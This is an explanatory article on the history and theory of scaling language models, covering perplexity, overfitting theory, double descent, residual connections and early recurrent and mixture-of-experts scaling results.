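# Transformers and the scaling of language models: why the gains from depth and size were unexpected

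## Language models, layers and how their quality is measured

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the text before it. The large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, which are sequences of arithmetic operations whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Nearly all of them use the transformer, a design from 2017. Developers have since made these networks larger and deeper, and the predictions kept getting better, which surprised many of the people who worked on them.

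It seems clear that the gains surprised researchers. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds programs to handle human language, and wrote that the growth and power of the models took many in the field "entirely by surprise". But the phrase is loose, and people recalling a surprise years later may have different things in mind. At least four things could have been unexpected, and a researcher might have foreseen only some of them.

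One surprise was that the gains from size continued. In the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen discussed GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020 and which was far larger than any earlier neural network. The increase in size continued to help, "to the surprise of most (including myself)", Branwen wrote. Many had expected it to bring little benefit, or even harm.

The gains were also smooth, though they could have jumped at one size and vanished at the next. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) point out that machine learning experiments usually give noisy results, whereas the average prediction error of large models falls so regularly that a developer can predict what a given improvement will cost. They describe this as a move away from "artisanal trial-and-error" towards engineering.

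The gains also required surprisingly little redesign. Earlier advances had come from inventing new kinds of network, so it was reasonable to expect that each big increase in size would require another invention. Participants at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI* were surprised that GPT-3's new behaviour came from simply scaling up data and computation.

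GPT-3 could translate sentences from English to French after seeing few examples or none, though nobody had trained it specifically to translate. This ability was useful as well as surprising. Better average prediction doesn't guarantee useful abilities, and those abilities may not appear gradually. Ganguli and colleagues compare performance on one task, which is a small part of everything a model predicts, to the weather on one day, which is harder to predict than the seasonal average. Someone who correctly predicted the error curve could still have been surprised by what the models could do.

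### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. If each word in "The ferry left at noon" is one token, a model that has read "The ferry left at" assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. It might give 0.10 to "noon", somewhat less to "dawn" and almost nothing to "refrigerator". The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it by hand.

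The model makes a prediction like this at every position. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), gives the rule for combining the predictions: the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. Here are some invented figures for the ferry.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
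|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| ferry | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| left | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| at | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| noon | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The product of these probabilities is one in ten million. Products like this shrink towards zero as a text gets longer, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and divide by the number of tokens. The loss is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Here the negative logarithms add up to 16.12, and much of that comes from "ferry", the one word that was hard to guess. Dividing by the five tokens gives a loss of 3.22 nats. The nat is the unit for natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would give every actual token a probability of 1 and have a loss of zero.

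Older papers mostly report perplexity instead, which is the same measurement on another scale. Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, calculate it per word as e raised to the average negative log probability. So

perplexity = e^loss, and loss = ln(perplexity).

The ferry sentence has a perplexity of about 25. A perplexity of 30 is a loss of ln(30), or about 3.40 nats per word.

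Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3 on any text in that language. A second model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each. Its perplexity on the text "red red red red blue" is 1.89, because it gives a high probability to four of the five words.

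An improvement that looks small in loss can look large in perplexity. Lowering the loss by 0.1 nats reduces perplexity by about 9.5 per cent from any starting point, so a perplexity of 30 becomes about 27.

### Why figures for words, tokens and characters don't compare

Loss and perplexity are averages per unit of text, and the unit can be almost anything. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 30 per word, which is a loss of 3.40 nats, and words average six characters including the space. Measured per character, the same predictions have a loss of 0.57 nats and a perplexity of about 1.76. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* warns that a character-level model can have a much lower perplexity than a word-level one without being any better. Jurafsky and Martin say that two perplexities are comparable only when the models use identical vocabularies.

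One can try to avoid the problem by using the total information in the text. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) observes that this total stays the same for a test text however one divides it. Bits per word times the number of words must therefore equal bits per byte times the number of bytes, where a byte is the storage that one ordinary English letter takes. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) accordingly lists bits per byte among the measures that do not depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

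Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, dispute this. Their argument can be illustrated with two untrained models that give every token in their vocabulary the same probability. If the first model's vocabulary is the 256 possible bytes, its loss is log₂(256), or 8 bits per byte. If the second has 65,536 tokens that average four bytes each, its loss is 16 bits per token, but only 4 bits per byte. The second model's loss per byte is half the first's entirely because of the tokenizer. Bits per byte still correctly measures how compactly a tokenizer and a model together encode a text, but the cleanest way to find out what size or depth contributes is to keep both the tokenizer and the test text fixed.

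A low loss does not guarantee good performance on a task. Jurafsky and Martin note that perplexity usually correlates with task performance, but they still recommend testing the model on the task itself. For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on a correct answer into three parts, which come from replying with one of the listed options, picking the right one, and spelling it out. Accuracy depends only on picking the right option. A model that just became better at replying in the expected format would therefore lower its loss on those answers without raising its accuracy.

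### Parameters, depth, width and training

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and model size is the number of parameters. Most of them belong to weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The network represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and the length of that vector is the width. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies the vector by a weight matrix and puts the result through a function whose graph bends. The next layer takes the output as its input, and depth is the number of layers applied one after another. Without the bend, a second layer could compute nothing that one layer couldn't, because multiplying by two matrices in a row is the same as multiplying by a single combined matrix.

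A network's size (its number of parameters) is easy to confuse with its depth (its number of layers). If each layer is one square matrix, a layer of width 1,000 has a million parameters, so four of them have 4 million, the same as a single layer of width 2,000. Evidence that bigger networks do better is therefore not by itself evidence that deeper ones do.

Training usually begins with random parameters and proceeds by gradient descent. The training program runs the model over some text, calculates the loss, and works out for each parameter how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. These slopes together form the gradient. The program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

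new value = old value − step size × slope.

Training repeats this step many times on new text. It finds the slopes by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss through the layers, multiplying at each one. The total number of arithmetic operations performed during training is the training compute, measured in FLOP.

Gradient descent lowers the loss on the training text, which is not quite the goal, because a model can do well there by memorising. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with an n-gram model, an older kind of language model that counts short sequences of words. They built one on four-word sequences from the works of Shakespeare, which contain fewer than 900,000 words. Once the model has produced "It cannot be", the counts allow only six continuations, and one of its generated lines, "It cannot be but so", comes directly from *King John*.

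A model overfits when it learns particulars of its training text that make it worse at predicting other text. Its training loss keeps falling while its loss on other text stalls or rises. Researchers therefore hold some text back from training and measure the loss on that. This check fails if test sentences get into the training text, and it becomes less reliable if researchers keep adjusting a model after seeing its test results. Jurafsky and Martin recommend using a third set of text, the development set, for all intermediate checks. More parameters give a network more capacity to memorise, so a claim that size helps has to be tested on held-out text.

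### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

Before the transformer, most neural language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. The summary is a vector of fixed length, the state h. At step t the network computes

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t),

where x_t is the vector for the current token and h_(t−1) is the state left over from the previous step.

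For the ferry sentence, the network starts from a state of zeros, h_0. It reads "The" and computes h_1 from h_0 and the vector for "The". It then reads "ferry" and computes h_2 from h_1 and the vector for "ferry". After "left" and "at" it has h_4, which a final output layer turns into probabilities for the fifth word. Everything the network can use about "The ferry left at" has to be in h_4. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, give the simplest version of f as g(U h_(t−1) + W x_t), where U and W are weight matrices and g is the bending function. The network uses the same U and W at every step, so a longer text needs no more parameters.

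It does need more time, because the network must compute h_2 before h_3 and h_3 before h_4, and extra hardware cannot change that order.

Recurrent networks can also have depth in the ordinary sense, with each layer after the first taking as input the sequence of states from the layer below. Depth is the number of layers, so it doesn't include the steps through the text. For backpropagation, however, a one-layer network that has read 100 tokens is a chain of 100 applications of f.

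The backward pass multiplies the signal by a factor at every step of that chain. If the factor is typically 0.9, about 0.00003 of the signal remains after 100 steps, and the network gets almost no information about how its processing of the first token affected the last prediction. This is the vanishing gradient problem. Jurafsky and Martin show why it matters with the sentence "The flights the airline was canceling were full." To predict "were", a network has to retain the plural "flights" past the singular "airline". They also describe a second difficulty, which is that the state must serve the current prediction while storing information for later ones.

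Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to deal with these problems. It adds a second vector, the context c, and controls it with gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the previous state and the current token. Multiplying by a number near 1 lets a value through, and multiplying by a number near 0 erases it. In words, with all multiplication done element by element:

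c_t = forget gate × c_(t−1) + add gate × new information

h_t = output gate × tanh(c_t)

Here tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. The forget gate controls how much of the old context is kept, the add gate how much new material is added, and the output gate how much of the context goes into the state used for the current prediction. In the airline sentence, a forget gate near 1 could preserve the information that the subject is plural while the network processes the four words in between. Because new material enters by addition, the signal in the backward pass can travel along the context with little loss as long as the forget gate stays near 1.

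An LSTM layer has about four times as many weights as a simple recurrent layer of the same width, because the three gates and the new information each need their own matrices. It still reads tokens one at a time and has a fixed-size memory, while the transformer removes the recurrence.

### What a power law is

When researchers plot loss against model size, data or training compute, the formula they most often fit is a power law. For model size N it reads

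loss = a × N^(−α),

where a is a constant and α, the scaling exponent, sets how fast the loss falls. Multiplying N by some factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor, whatever the starting point. Suppose that α is 0.1, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic. Then every tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. A loss of 4.00 nats becomes 3.18, and after another tenfold increase 2.52.

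On ordinary axes this is a curve that gets flatter and flatter. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(loss) = log(a) − α × log(N),

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. Logarithmic axes do the same thing graphically. Each step to the right stands for a multiplication of N, each step down for a division of the loss, and a power law pairs equal steps with equal steps. Ganguli and colleagues treat a straight line on such a plot and a power law as equivalent descriptions.

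The straight line can hide how quickly the absolute gains shrink. In the example, the first tenfold increase reduced the loss by 0.82 nats and the second by only 0.65, though the second added ten times as many parameters. Halving the loss would take a model 1,024 times as large. So those who expected diminishing returns were right about absolute gains, even if the power law held perfectly. They would have been wrong to expect the proportional gain from multiplying the size by a given factor to shrink too, because it stays the same for as long as the line stays straight.

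On logarithmic axes, the line of loss against model size cannot stay straight forever. Nobody can predict every word of a text with certainty, so some loss would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. Many fitted formulas include this irreducible loss, E, as an added constant: loss = E + a × N^(−α). The curve then levels off as it approaches E. Ganguli and colleagues say that this limit is difficult to estimate precisely in advance, and a forecaster whose points all lie on a straight line cannot tell from them how far away the bend is.

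## What theory predicted about larger and deeper networks

By the mid-2010s, researchers had two good reasons to doubt that neural networks would keep improving as they grew. A network with too many parameters might memorise its training data, and one with too many layers might hardly train at all. A network that memorises has low loss on its training data but high loss on held-out data, while one that fails to train has high loss on both.

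### Too many parameters for the data

Suppose someone fits a curve to ten noisy measurements. A straight line has two parameters and may miss a real bend. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through all ten points, but it follows the noise as well as the trend and may swing wildly in between. Statisticians split the expected squared error of such a fit into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

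Bias comes from a family of curves that is too rigid to match the truth. Variance comes from the fitted curve's dependence on the particular ten measurements. Adding parameters usually lowers the bias and raises the variance, so the error on new data falls and then rises, forming a U when plotted against the number of parameters. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) describe the search for the "sweet spot" at the bottom of the U as conventional wisdom. They also quote a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

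The U is a rule of thumb, but statistical learning theory has theorems on the same subject. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains them for non-specialists. The theorems concern the capacity of a family of models, meaning its flexibility in fitting any data. The best-known measure of capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the family can, for some arrangement of the points, divide between two labels in every possible way. A straight line can divide three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways. No line can separate one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other, and every other arrangement of four points also has a division that no line can make, so straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3.

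If the VC dimension is finite, then with high probability every model in the family satisfies

|error on new data − error on training data| ≤ ε.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound ε on the gap between training and test error is about √(d/m) for VC dimension d and m training examples. A small family of functions therefore can't overfit badly when there is plenty of data. A neural network's capacity rises with its number of weights. If d is roughly the number of parameters, a network with 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 training images has an ε of about 5.7, which limits the gap to 570 percentage points. Two error rates can never differ by more than 100 points, so theorists call such a bound vacuous.

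A model with a vacuous bound can still generalise well because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, limited capacity is necessary only for a guarantee of good generalisation. The guarantee has to cover the worst possible distribution of data, and photographs or English sentences may be much easier to learn from. The number of parameters is also an unreliable measure of capacity. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension, because a sufficiently rapid wave can match any labelling of suitably chosen points. The bounds therefore did not imply that very large networks must overfit, though the textbooks encouraged that conclusion.

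### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested what large networks could memorise. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave every training image a random label, so that the labels had no relation to the pictures. They trained the same networks on the true and the random labels, with the same training settings. The networks below fitted at least 99.8 per cent of their training labels in both cases.

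| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 10.48% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of about a million training images in 1,000 classes, an Inception network still fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels. The networks could even fit labels attached to images of pure noise.

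Gradient descent could not have fitted 50,000 random labels if it only ever reached a small, simple subset of the networks that an architecture allows. This ruled out defending the classical account by arguing that the networks' effective capacity is low. Regularisation, the general name for measures that discourage overfitting, didn't explain the results either. When Zhang and colleagues randomly cropped the training images and penalised large weights, the two measures together raised the small Inception's accuracy on true labels from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent, but most of its ability to generalise was there without them.

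The network and the training procedure were the same in both runs, so any explanation of the difference between 86 and 10 per cent has to involve the data, which VC dimension leaves out by design.

Tighter bounds of the same type would not help with noisy data. Suppose that a tenth of all labels are wrong at random. Even the best possible model then disagrees with a tenth of new labels, while a network that fits its training labels perfectly has a training error of zero. Sterkenburg and colleagues show that the gap between this network's training error and its error on new data is therefore at least 10 percentage points, however much data there is.

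### Double descent

The random-label experiment kept the size of each network fixed. Belkin and colleagues varied the size, using a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values, so that only the N weights of the second layer are fitted. They trained it on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. As N grew toward 10,000, the test error followed the classical U, falling and then climbing to a sharp peak. At N = 10,000, the smallest size that fits every training image exactly, the network had no predictive ability. Beyond that size the error fell again and ended below the bottom of the U. They named this curve double descent.

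They found a similar curve for an ordinary two-layer network with all its weights trained, on 4,000 images of digits in ten classes. The network first fitted the data perfectly at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of image and class. A network with only about 50 hidden units has that many parameters, so it is easy to pass the peak without noticing.

The proposed explanation is that a network at the peak has essentially one way to fit the data, which may be very contorted. A larger network has many ways, and the fitting procedure tends to pick one with small weights, which gives a smoother function. In an illustration with ten data points, the total size of the weights, adjusted for the number of features, was about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000. The curve with 4,000 features was visibly smoother.

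Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, extended the result to networks that people used in practice. They varied the width of an 18-layer image network and trained each version for up to 4,000 passes over CIFAR-10. In one series, they replaced 15 per cent of the labels at random. They also trained six-layer transformers of different widths to translate, including from German to English. Test error peaked where a network was just large enough to fit its training data. Wrong labels made the peak more prominent. Without them, the peak on CIFAR-10 shrank to a plateau, but it remained for translation and for a version of the image task with 100 classes.

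"Deep Double Descent" defined effective model complexity as the largest number of training examples that a given training procedure can fit with almost no error. Test error peaks when this number is close to the number of examples available. Longer training raises effective model complexity, so a single large network can improve, get worse and improve again during one run. Extra data can also make a network worse by bringing the number of examples close to its effective complexity. For some widths, a transformer trained on 18,000 sentence pairs translated worse than one trained on 4,000.

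Researchers still dispute how much of the classical account this overturns. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that physicists and statisticians had seen double descent about three decades earlier and that it occurs in linear models too. Newer bounds that account for how far the trained network can be compressed can follow the second descent. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measures how many parameters a network effectively uses on test data and finds that this number falls as the network grows past the peak, so a bigger network may be simpler by that measure. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity, which is a property of an individual trained model, to good generalisation, whereas the classical theorems do connect the capacity of a whole family of models to it.

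### Why seeing the data once makes a difference

The image networks in these experiments trained repeatedly on small data sets until they fitted them. Large language models typically train on most of their text only once, so at each step the model predicts new text before its parameters are adjusted to fit that text. The training loss is therefore close to a held-out loss, except where the text contains duplicates.

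When images are labelled at random, a network that sees each image only once can't predict the labels better than chance, because the earlier images don't help it predict the next label. Zhang and colleagues observed that their networks began to fit random labels only after going through the training set several times. Similarly, memorising a passage of text lowers the training loss only if the passage appears again in the training data.

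A model trained in this way is usually far from fitting its text perfectly, which puts it on the left-hand side of the U, where even the classical account predicts that more parameters will help. Belkin and colleagues made a similar point about images, estimating that a network might need about a billion parameters to fit ImageNet exactly. Many networks of the time had fewer, so they argued that the classical regime was the right one for understanding them. The estimate looks too high, given that the Inception network fitted 95 per cent of random labels on ImageNet with a small fraction of that number. But the direction of the argument is right, because a larger dataset takes a larger network to fit exactly.

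*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models scale, and suggests that ordinary practices such as stopping training early may be the reason. Neither stopping early nor training on each text only once guarantees that a larger model will be better. Training and held-out loss can be close together and still both be high, for example because the model has too little text to learn from.

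*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld et al., 2019) used an earlier kind of language model, a recurrent network, on a standard corpus of 0.9 million words. The network had 20 million parameters, not counting its word vectors, or about 22 per word of the corpus. Researchers trained such models for many passes over the data and had trouble with overfitting. The paper found that, with the amount of data fixed, enlarging a network lowered its error until the error levelled off, and at some point it began to rise. Researchers used to corpora of this size had reason to expect little from a much larger model.

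### Signals that shrink or grow at every layer

The doubt about depth began with the way gradient descent calculates its slopes. Consider a network in which each layer turns one number into another, so that x_1 = f_1(x_0), x_2 = f_2(x_1) and so on up to x_L. By the chain rule of calculus, the effect of the first number on the loss is

d(loss)/dx_0 = d(loss)/dx_L × f_L′ × f_(L−1)′ × … × f_1′,

with one derivative for every layer. With derivatives of 0.9, a hundred layers therefore leave about 0.00003 of the signal, the same vanishing gradient as in a recurrent network that has read a hundred tokens. If each derivative is 1.1, the signal grows about 13,800 times, which is an exploding gradient. With a vanishing gradient the early layers barely change during training, and with an exploding one the updates can be so large that training breaks down.

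The acceptable range for the average derivative narrows as networks get deeper. To keep the signal within a factor of ten of its original strength, the average must be between about 0.79 and 1.26 in a ten-layer network, and between about 0.977 and 1.023 in a hundred-layer network. In a real network each derivative is a matrix, which can shrink a signal in some directions and stretch it in others, but these effects compound across layers in the same way.

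By 2015, researchers had partly solved this problem by choosing the sizes of the initial random weights more carefully and adding normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network to a standard range. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues credit these methods with allowing networks of tens of layers to start learning, but they found that deeper networks still performed worse than shallower ones.

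### Deeper networks that fitted worse

Kaiming He and colleagues found that a plain 56-layer network had a higher test error on CIFAR-10 than a 20-layer one. Its training error was also higher, whereas overfitting from the extra parameters would have lowered it. The same thing happened on ImageNet with 18 and 34 layers. They called this the degradation problem.

This result is strange because a deeper network can always copy a shallower one. Adding 16 layers that pass their input through unchanged to the trained 18-layer network gives a 34-layer network with exactly the same error. A good solution therefore existed, but gradient descent didn't find it. Training for three times as long didn't remove the problem. Vanishing gradients didn't seem to be the cause either, because the researchers checked the gradients in these normalised networks and found that they had healthy sizes. They guessed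 that very deep plain networks might learn at an exponentially low rate, and left the reason for later work.

Their remedy was the residual connection, which adds the input of a small group of layers to its output:

y = x + F(x).

F is the function the layers compute, and they only have to learn a correction to x. If it is best to leave x unchanged, training can push the weights in F towards zero, which is probably easier than getting several layers to reproduce their input exactly. The addition needs no parameters, so the plain and residual networks compared here are the same size at each depth. The figures are error rates on ImageNet images held out from training.

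| Network | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| With residual connections | 27.88% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers the connections made almost no difference to the final error. With them, going from 18 to 34 layers lowered the error by nearly three percentage points instead of raising it slightly, and the training error fell too. A 152-layer version, with a somewhat different arrangement inside each group, had an error of 21.43 per cent.

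### How the connection changes the derivative

With a residual connection, the derivative of one group of layers is 1 + F′ instead of F′. For two groups in a row, the product is

(1 + F_2′)(1 + F_1′) = 1 + F_1′ + F_2′ + F_2′F_1′.

The 1 at the front represents a path along which the signal travels back without passing through any weights. Suppose each F′ is 0.001. A hundred plain layers with that derivative would multiply the signal by 10^(−300), while a hundred residual groups would multiply it by 1.001^100, or about 1.1.

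He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, derive the general version: the signal reaching any group is the signal at the top multiplied by 1 plus a term from the layers in between. The gradient would vanish only if that term were close to −1 for all the training examples at once, which they consider unlikely. Even with the connection, though, the signal would explode if every F′ were 0.1, and if every F′ were −0.1 it would shrink just as it does in the plain network with derivatives of 0.9.

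They also tested the effect of obstructing the direct path. Their original 110-layer network had 54 residual groups and an error of 6.61 per cent on CIFAR-10. Halving x at every connection multiplies the direct signal by 0.5^54, or about 6 × 10^(−17), and raised the error to more than 20 per cent. In another version, x went through a small layer of trainable weights. Those weights could have learned to leave x unchanged, so the new network could represent everything the original could. Its error was nevertheless 12.22 per cent, and its training error also rose, so training had again failed to find a better solution that the network could represent.

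Once deep networks could be trained, the older worry about size returned. In 2015, He and colleagues built a residual network with 1,202 layers and 19.4 million parameters. It fitted the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, with a training error below 0.1 per cent, but its test error was 7.93 per cent, compared with 6.43 per cent for the best run with 110 layers. They attributed the higher test error to overfitting.

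All of these were image networks. Stacked LSTMs also had limits on useful depth, and the transformer included residual connections from the start.

### The learning curves that theory predicted

Theorists did offer numerical predictions about one part of the problem, the amount of data. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, review this work. Most of it predicts that error falls as a power of the number of training examples m:

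error ∝ m^β, with β equal to −0.5 or −1.

Estimating a coin's probability of heads is a familiar example of an exponent of −0.5. After m tosses of a fair coin, the estimate is typically off by about 0.5/√m. The error is about 0.05 after 100 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times smaller.

The exponent −1 can arise when the data contain no noise and some model in the family is exactly right. A model that errs on a fraction p of examples has probability (1 − p)^m, or about e^(−pm), of making no mistakes on m examples. Models with p well above 1/m will almost certainly have made a mistake, so the learner can discard them. The remaining error is therefore around 1/m, and doubling the data halves it. Some calculations using methods from statistical physics give −2 under more special assumptions.

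These formulas describe a model of fixed capacity that receives more and more data. When the model runs out of capacity, its error should level off. The formulas don't predict how much a model improves when parameters are added. On model size, the work that Hestness and colleagues review suggests only that the number of parameters needed to fit m examples should grow as m to a power between 0.5 and 1. Even for data, the predicted exponents matched real networks poorly, since the measured exponents were mostly between −0.07 and −0.35.

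Theory therefore allowed for gains from both size and depth. The capacity bounds were uninformative about very large networks, and the copying argument implied that adding layers need never worsen the best achievable fit. But a developer planning to enlarge a network tenfold could not have calculated from these results how far the loss would fall, or whether it would fall as regularly as before. In 2019, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted a smooth formula for error as a function of both model size and data, but left its theoretical explanation open. Theories of why such curves should be power laws came later. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, still writes that no single classical framework can explain the success of deep learning.

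## What recurrent language models gained from size and depth

By 2018, researchers could use many published results to guess how much better a larger language model would be. These results showed that more data and more parameters helped, at least on large collections of text. The results on depth were discouraging, and on the small benchmarks that many researchers used, most of the progress seemed to come from new designs.

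### More text for simple models

Evidence that more data helps predates the success of neural language models. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, noted that hundreds of billions of words were available online, yet researchers still compared most methods on a million words or fewer. They trained several learning methods on up to a billion words to choose between commonly confused words, such as "principal" and "principle", a task that needs no manual labelling. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the data grew by a given factor, and no method was close to levelling off at the usual corpus size. They suggested that the field might do better to spend less on algorithms and more on collecting text.

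In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) took n-gram models much further, training on up to 2 trillion tokens and storing up to 300 billion short word sequences. Any such model needs a rule for sequences that never occurred in training. The standard rule, Kneser–Ney smoothing, shifts some probability to them from sequences that did occur. The paper's alternative, Stupid Backoff, needs less computation. It looks up a shorter sequence and multiplies its frequency by a fixed factor. The resulting scores don't add up to 1, but their quality approached that of Kneser–Ney as the data grew. An n-gram model stores more entries when it is trained on more text, so this experiment couldn't separate the effect of data from that of model size.

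### Larger recurrent networks on a billion words

In 2013, Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues published the *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, which gave neural networks a large public test. They removed duplicate sentences from a collection of English text, reducing it from 2.9 billion words to 0.8 billion, and then shuffled the remaining sentences. Because of the shuffling, the benchmark cannot test whether a model can use context from earlier sentences.

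The best n-gram model that Chelba and colleagues tested had 1.76 billion parameters and used Kneser–Ney smoothing. It reached a perplexity of 67.6, compared with 79.9 for Katz, an older smoothing method. When they cut the stored sequences from 1.1 billion to 15 million, Katz did better, with a perplexity of 127.5 compared with 243.2 for Kneser–Ney. The results of comparing two methods at one model size therefore might not hold at another.

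They also trained recurrent networks alongside a component that used n-gram features. Perplexity was 58.3 with 256 units in the recurrent state, 54.5 with 512 and 51.3 with 1,024. Each doubling of the units lowered perplexity by about 6 per cent and doubled the training time, which reached 240 hours for the largest network. As far as they knew, nobody had reported a larger recurrent language model.

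Three years later, Jozefowicz and colleagues used an LSTM to lower the best perplexity for a single model from 51.3 to 30.0. Their model had 1.04 billion parameters, compared with 20 billion for the previous record holder. The total is misleading because 820 million of the 1.04 billion were in the output layer, which has to be enormous for a model that chooses among almost 800,000 words. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) counted the parameters in the LSTM layers separately, and these grew a great deal from one model to the next.

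| Units in the LSTM state | Layers | Parameters in the LSTM layers | All parameters | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 2.4 million | 0.82 billion | 54.1 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 4.7 million | 0.82 billion | 48.2 |
| 2,048 | 1 | 9.4 million | 0.83 billion | 43.7 |
| 8,192 | 2 | 151 million | 1.8 billion | 30.6 |

Doubling the LSTM parameters lowered perplexity by about 11 per cent the first time and 9 per cent the second. The largest model has 16 times as many LSTM parameters as the next largest, and its perplexity is 30 per cent lower, or about 8.5 per cent per doubling. So the gain per doubling shrank only slowly while the LSTM layers grew 63-fold. However, four models are limited evidence, and the largest also had a second layer and stronger regularisation.

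The regularisation was dropout, which sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero at each training step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. A single-layer LSTM with 3.3 billion parameters had a perplexity of 37.9 without dropout and 32.2 with it. Jozefowicz and colleagues were surprised that even their single-layer LSTM with 2,048 units overfitted a corpus this large if they trained it for long enough.

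Jozefowicz and colleagues wrote that "Unsurprisingly, size matters". They stopped at the largest models that would fit in a GPU's memory. A GPU is the type of processor researchers usually use to train neural networks. Their best results took three weeks on 32 GPUs.

### More parameters for the same arithmetic

In an ordinary network every parameter takes part in every prediction, so a model with twice as many weights needs about twice as much arithmetic per word. Shazeer and colleagues avoided this with a mixture-of-experts layer, which they put between two LSTM layers. It contains many small networks, the experts, and a gating network that decides which of them to run for each word. The layer's output is

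y = g_1 E_1(x) + g_2 E_2(x) + … + g_n E_n(x),

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i is the weight that the gating network gives it. In the language models all but four of these weights were zero, and the program skipped the experts with zero weight. Each expert had about a million parameters. A layer with 4,096 experts thus held more than 4 billion parameters but used only about 4 million of them for any one word.

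The gating network tended to pick the same few experts, which then received more training and became even more likely to be picked. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use. Without it, the busiest expert in a 256-expert model handled 17.8 times the average load. The penalty lowered the model's perplexity from 39.8 to about 35.6.

On the One Billion Word Benchmark, a model with four experts, all always active, had a perplexity of 45.0. The table gives perplexities for larger models that needed almost the same amount of arithmetic per word. Its last two columns are for a corpus of Google News text, which each model went through only once.

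| Experts | Parameters, without word vectors and output layer | One Billion Word Benchmark | News, after 10 billion words | News, after 100 billion words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.27 billion | 36.0 | 42.8 | 35.3 |
| 1,024 | 1.1 billion | 34.6 | 40.3 | 32.7 |
| 4,096 | 4.3 billion | 34.1 | 38.9 | 30.9 |
| 16,384 | 17 billion | not tested | 38.2 | 29.7 |
| 65,536 | 69 billion | not tested | 38.2 | 28.9 |
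| 131,072 | 138 billion | not tested | 39.8 | 29.2 |

On the smaller corpus, going from 1.1 to 4.3 billion parameters lowered perplexity by only 1.4 per cent. Shazeer and colleagues suspected that the amount of data was limiting the gain, and results on the larger news corpus supported this. After training on 100 billion words, the same increase in parameters lowered perplexity by 5.5 per cent, and perplexity kept falling up to 69 billion parameters. It rose slightly at 138 billion, which they thought might be because the model used too small a fraction of the network for each word. After only 10 billion words, perplexity had stopped improving at 17 billion parameters. The results from the smaller corpus alone could therefore have suggested that about a billion parameters was enough.

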